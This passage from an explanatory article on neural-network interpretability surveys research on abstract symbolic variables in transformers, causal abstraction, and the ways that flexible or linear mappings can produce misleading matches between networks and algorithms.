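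Patching early layers at the last word of each example shifted the output in this direction, and so did patching middle layers at the end of the prompt. For the retrieval heads, the researchers used two prompts with the same pattern but the opposite word order in the unfinished example. Patching late layers at the end of the prompt then shifted the output towards the other word. The heads also attended mostly to the positions that the proposal predicts.

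Yang, Campbell and colleagues then switched heads off, starting with those that had the largest effects. For each of the three types, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they started instead with the heads in the same layers that had the smallest effects, they had to switch off almost all of the model's heads to do as much damage. Together with the patching, this shows that these heads can control the answer and that the model needs them. Few of the other results on abstract representations include both tests.

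The variables were not perfectly abstract. The outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads were most alike when two words had the same role, but still retained some information about the words themselves. The researchers suggest that this may be why a problem's content sometimes affects a model's reasoning, much as it affects people's, when only the form should matter.

A head's score as a symbolic induction head had a correlation of 0.82 with its score as a contributor to function vectors, so the two groups of heads largely overlap on this task. This may still be compatible with the claim by Opiełka and colleagues that the heads behind function vectors are not the abstract ones, because the same heads could generalize across words but not across formats. Yang, Campbell and colleagues changed the words and kept the format the same, whereas Opiełka and colleagues changed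 the format.

### When the words give the answer away

Llama's training data are too varied to show why these heads formed. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, therefore trained small transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns, with one complete example in each prompt. Symbol abstraction heads appeared in an early layer, but symbolic induction and retrieval heads did not appear at all. The networks instead seemed to apply the pattern by gradually rotating their representations of the two possible answers.

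To test whether a network used its representation of a role, Li and Webb averaged the activations at the third word over many ABA prompts and did the same for ABB prompts. They then took a new ABA prompt and, at its third word, subtracted the ABA average from the activations and added the ABB average, in every layer at once. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the network then gave the answer that the other pattern required. A high flip rate means that one change, calculated from prompts with some words, has the same effect in prompts with other words.

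They then added a shortcut to some training sets by restricting a fraction of the words to a single role, either A or B. The flip rate was 98 percent when this fraction was zero, and fell to nearly zero when it reached 100 percent, so that a word's identity always revealed its role. Accuracy on prompts like those in training stayed close to 100 percent throughout, so measuring it alone would not have distinguished the networks.

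Li and Webb measured the flip rates on prompts in which words had swapped their usual roles, but the high accuracy was on prompts that kept those roles. The low flip rate therefore does not directly show how the biased networks processed familiar prompts. Their mistakes on the swapped prompts are better evidence that they had learned associations between words and roles. With a vocabulary of 100 words, accuracy on the swapped prompts fell as the bias increased. Networks with a much larger vocabulary still got these prompts right at every level of bias, perhaps because learning a role for each of thousands of words is harder than learning the pattern.

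Even without any bias, the flip rate depended on the size of the vocabulary. It was zero with 50 words, 5 percent with 100, and close to 100 percent with 500 or more. With 100 words, increasing the number of patterns from two to ten raised it from 5 to 95 percent. These rates were measured when a network first became accurate. Networks with small vocabularies first learned a solution that worked on new prompts without a role representation, and developed that abstraction only after much more training.

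A comparison of two network sizes supports the idea that squeezing a network can help. With a vocabulary of 50 words, a network with 12 layers and 86 million weights had a flip rate of zero when it first became accurate, while one with two layers and half a million weights had a flip rate of 96 percent. The larger network's flip rate rose only after about 6.5 times as much training. Li and Webb suggest that the smaller network lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut. But its layers were both fewer and narrower, so the result does not isolate the effect of a bottleneck. The larger network also reached a high flip rate without squeezing when the vocabulary was larger.

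Changes to the architecture made much less difference. With 10,000 words, transformers that used separate weights at each position had a flip rate of 100 percent, and so did transformers that could not distinguish what a head looks for from what it copies. Replacing the usual attention calculation with a small network lowered the rate to about 90 percent. A plain network without attention also reached 100 percent in all five runs, though it needed about twice as much training as a transformer to become accurate. This last result is weaker evidence for a variable like A, because the plain network has no separate activations for the third word. Li and Webb therefore changed the whole hidden layer, which may have operated a general switch between ABA and ABB. They acknowledge that it is unknown how this network implements the mechanism.

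Li and Webb also used probes to see where a transformer represents roles. They trained the probes on one pattern and tested them on the other, which separates a word's role from whether it is the right answer. The probes followed the role perfectly up to layer 4 and the right answer perfectly from layer 7 onwards. In these networks, the general variable appears early, and a particular word replaces it near the output.

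### Matching a network to a simpler model

Saying that a network "uses the variable A" compares the network to a short algorithm. Causal abstraction makes such comparisons precise. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern gave a widely used definition of it in 2019. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use causal abstraction to explain what it means for a brain or a network to carry out an algorithm.

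One of their examples is a task about two pairs of objects, such as squares and circles. The task is to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching shapes or both contain different ones. A simple algorithm for this has two inner variables. B₁ is 1 if the shapes in the left pair match and 0 if they differ, and B₂ is the same for the right pair. It answers "yes" if B₁ = B₂.

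Now take a network whose inputs x₁ to x₄ are 1 for a square and 0 for a circle. Its first hidden layer has four units:

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), b = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), c = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), d = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The activations a and b are both 0 when the shapes in the left pair match, and one of them is 1 when the shapes differ. The same is true of c and d for the right pair. The later layers combine the four activations into an output that is 0 for "yes" and positive for "no". To compare the network with the algorithm, we translate a and b into B₁, which is 1 when a and b are equal, and translate c and d into B₂ in the same way.

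Suppose the input has two squares on the left, and a square and a circle on the right. Then a = b = 0, c = 0 and d = 1, so B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0 and the answer is "no". Running the network on an input with a circle and a square on the left gives a = 1 and b = 0. If we copy these two activations into the original run, the later layers receive the same activations as they would for two pairs of different shapes, so the network answers "yes". The corresponding change in the algorithm sets B₁ to 0, which makes it equal to B₂, so the algorithm also answers "yes".

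The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the two agree in this way for every such change. In symbols, if τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates changes to the network into changes to the algorithm, then

τ(network after change i) = algorithm after change ω(i)

In the strictest version, called constructive abstraction, each variable in the algorithm has its own separate group of units, and some units may be left over. Several states of a group can correspond to one value. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that the algorithm cannot distinguish these states. Here, a = 1 with b = 0 and a = 0 with b = 1 both mean "different", so the algorithm leaves out which of the two shapes is the square. This subtracts detail from the description, but the network can keep that detail as long as it doesn't affect the answer.

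Geiger and colleagues report that an earlier search found no such groups of units in a network trained on this kind of task. Rotating the layer's activations, however, revealed the two variables, each as a set of directions instead of a set of units. Researchers usually train the rotation so that swapping activations along the chosen directions makes the network give the output the algorithm would. They then test it on pairs of inputs not used to train the rotation.

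### Why any network can match any algorithm

If a rotation is allowed, more complicated translations might be too. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that with no restriction on the translation, any network that solves a task can match any algorithm for that task. The proof's main assumptions are that every layer is injective, every possible output can be produced from each layer, and the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables.

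An injective layer has a different state for each input, so a sufficiently complicated translation can work like a lookup table that assigns each state whatever values the algorithm's variables should have. After researchers change one variable, the translation back to the network can map to a state that already leads to the desired answer. The agreement then comes from the translation and isn't evidence of how the network works. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that transformers are almost surely injective, so the main assumption, injectivity, is realistic for language models.

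Sutter, Minder and colleagues also found such translations in practice. In one task, a language model completes sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear translation, models with random weights matched the algorithm perfectly, although they could not do the task. A match found with such a flexible translation is therefore little evidence that a model uses the algorithm.

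### Restricting the translation

One response is to allow only linear translations, since later layers can use linear formats most easily. In the experiments with names, linear translations worked well only after most of the model's training, and their success roughly followed the model's own ability. But some networks may represent variables non-linearly, and a linear translation would miss those. Sutter, Minder and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible a translation should be, and compare the problem to the old dispute about how powerful a probe should be.

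In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that even a linear translation can find a variable that the network doesn't use. They imagine a language model with one extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. A separate direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

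Some invented numbers show how the two can combine. Let the gender neuron be g = −2 for "the man" and g = 2 for "the woman". Both subjects are singular, so the number direction is n = −1 for both, and a positive n would produce a plural verb. Now describe the layer by the sum s = g + n and the difference d = g − n, which is a linear translation. For "the man", s = −3 and d = −1. For "the woman", s = 1. If we copy s from "the woman" into the run for "the man" and leave d alone, translating back gives

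g = (s + d)/2 = 0 and n = (s − d)/2 = 1

The model now continues "the man" with "are". The model has no rule that women take plural verbs, and the gender neuron does nothing, but the swap makes it look as if the model follows such a rule. The swap worked because s mixes a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that controls the output.

The researchers found the same thing in Pythia-1B, a real language model, using translations only slightly more flexible than rotations. This example is harmless because nobody would believe in a rule about women and plural verbs, but their other example is more worrying. In "27 + 64 = 91", the ones digits add up to more than 9, so a person carries 1 to the tens. If Llama 3.1 8B stores the carry as a variable, copying its value from "18 + 11", which has no carry, should change the answer to 81. Rotations had failed to find this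 variable, but the more flexible translations found directions that behaved as a carry variable would.

When Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed these two directions, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Removing two random directions left it at about 99.1 percent on average. The model therefore seems to barely need the supposed carry variable, though models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. This is why it is important that Yang, Campbell and colleagues switched off heads in their experiments. Li and Webb did not run an equivalent test, but they computed their role vectors from averages instead of training them to produce the desired answers, which makes this kind of illusion less likely.

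Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks work in the same way without first specifying an algorithm. They make many variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task, then test whether representations are more alike among variants of one network than between the two networks. On sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, models from the same family averaged 0.73 or 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, while pairs from different families averaged 0.13. This agrees with earlier work that found different mechanisms in the two families. The method can show that two models share a mechanism, but someone still has to study one of them to learn whether the mechanism is abstract.

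### Requiring the match to generalize

In response to the triviality proof, Geiger and colleagues accept that a network carries out, in a minimal sense, every algorithm that some translation can match to it, because the translation gives the researcher control over the network. But they deny that every such match explains the network's behaviour, because a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with inputs that the researcher didn't use to find the match.

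They illustrate this with a second circuit for the task with two pairs. This circuit calculates B₁, then works out the final answer directly from all four inputs without storing B₂. One can still recover B₂ by checking whether B₁ agrees with the answer, so a translation can match this circuit to the original algorithm. But the circuit and the algorithm could behave differently if the task changes. Suppose the right-hand pair is made of arrows pointing up or down. A system that stores B₂ only has to learn to tell whether two arrows match, and the rest of its computation can stay the same. If a child who had mastered the task with shapes failed with arrows, we would conclude that the child had no general variable for "same".

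This requirement rules out many of the matches that the triviality proof allows. Sutter, Minder and colleagues found a translation using one set of names, but it failed on sentences with entirely different names because, like a lookup table, it had no entries for them.

But generalization to new inputs of the same kind is not enough by itself. The false rule about women and plural verbs also worked on sentences that Sutter, Yao and colleagues had left out of their search for it, because both directions it combined were fairly general. Removing the directions is a better test when the network can already do the task. Another is to change the conditions so that a shortcut would fail, as Li and Webb did when they swapped the usual roles of words.
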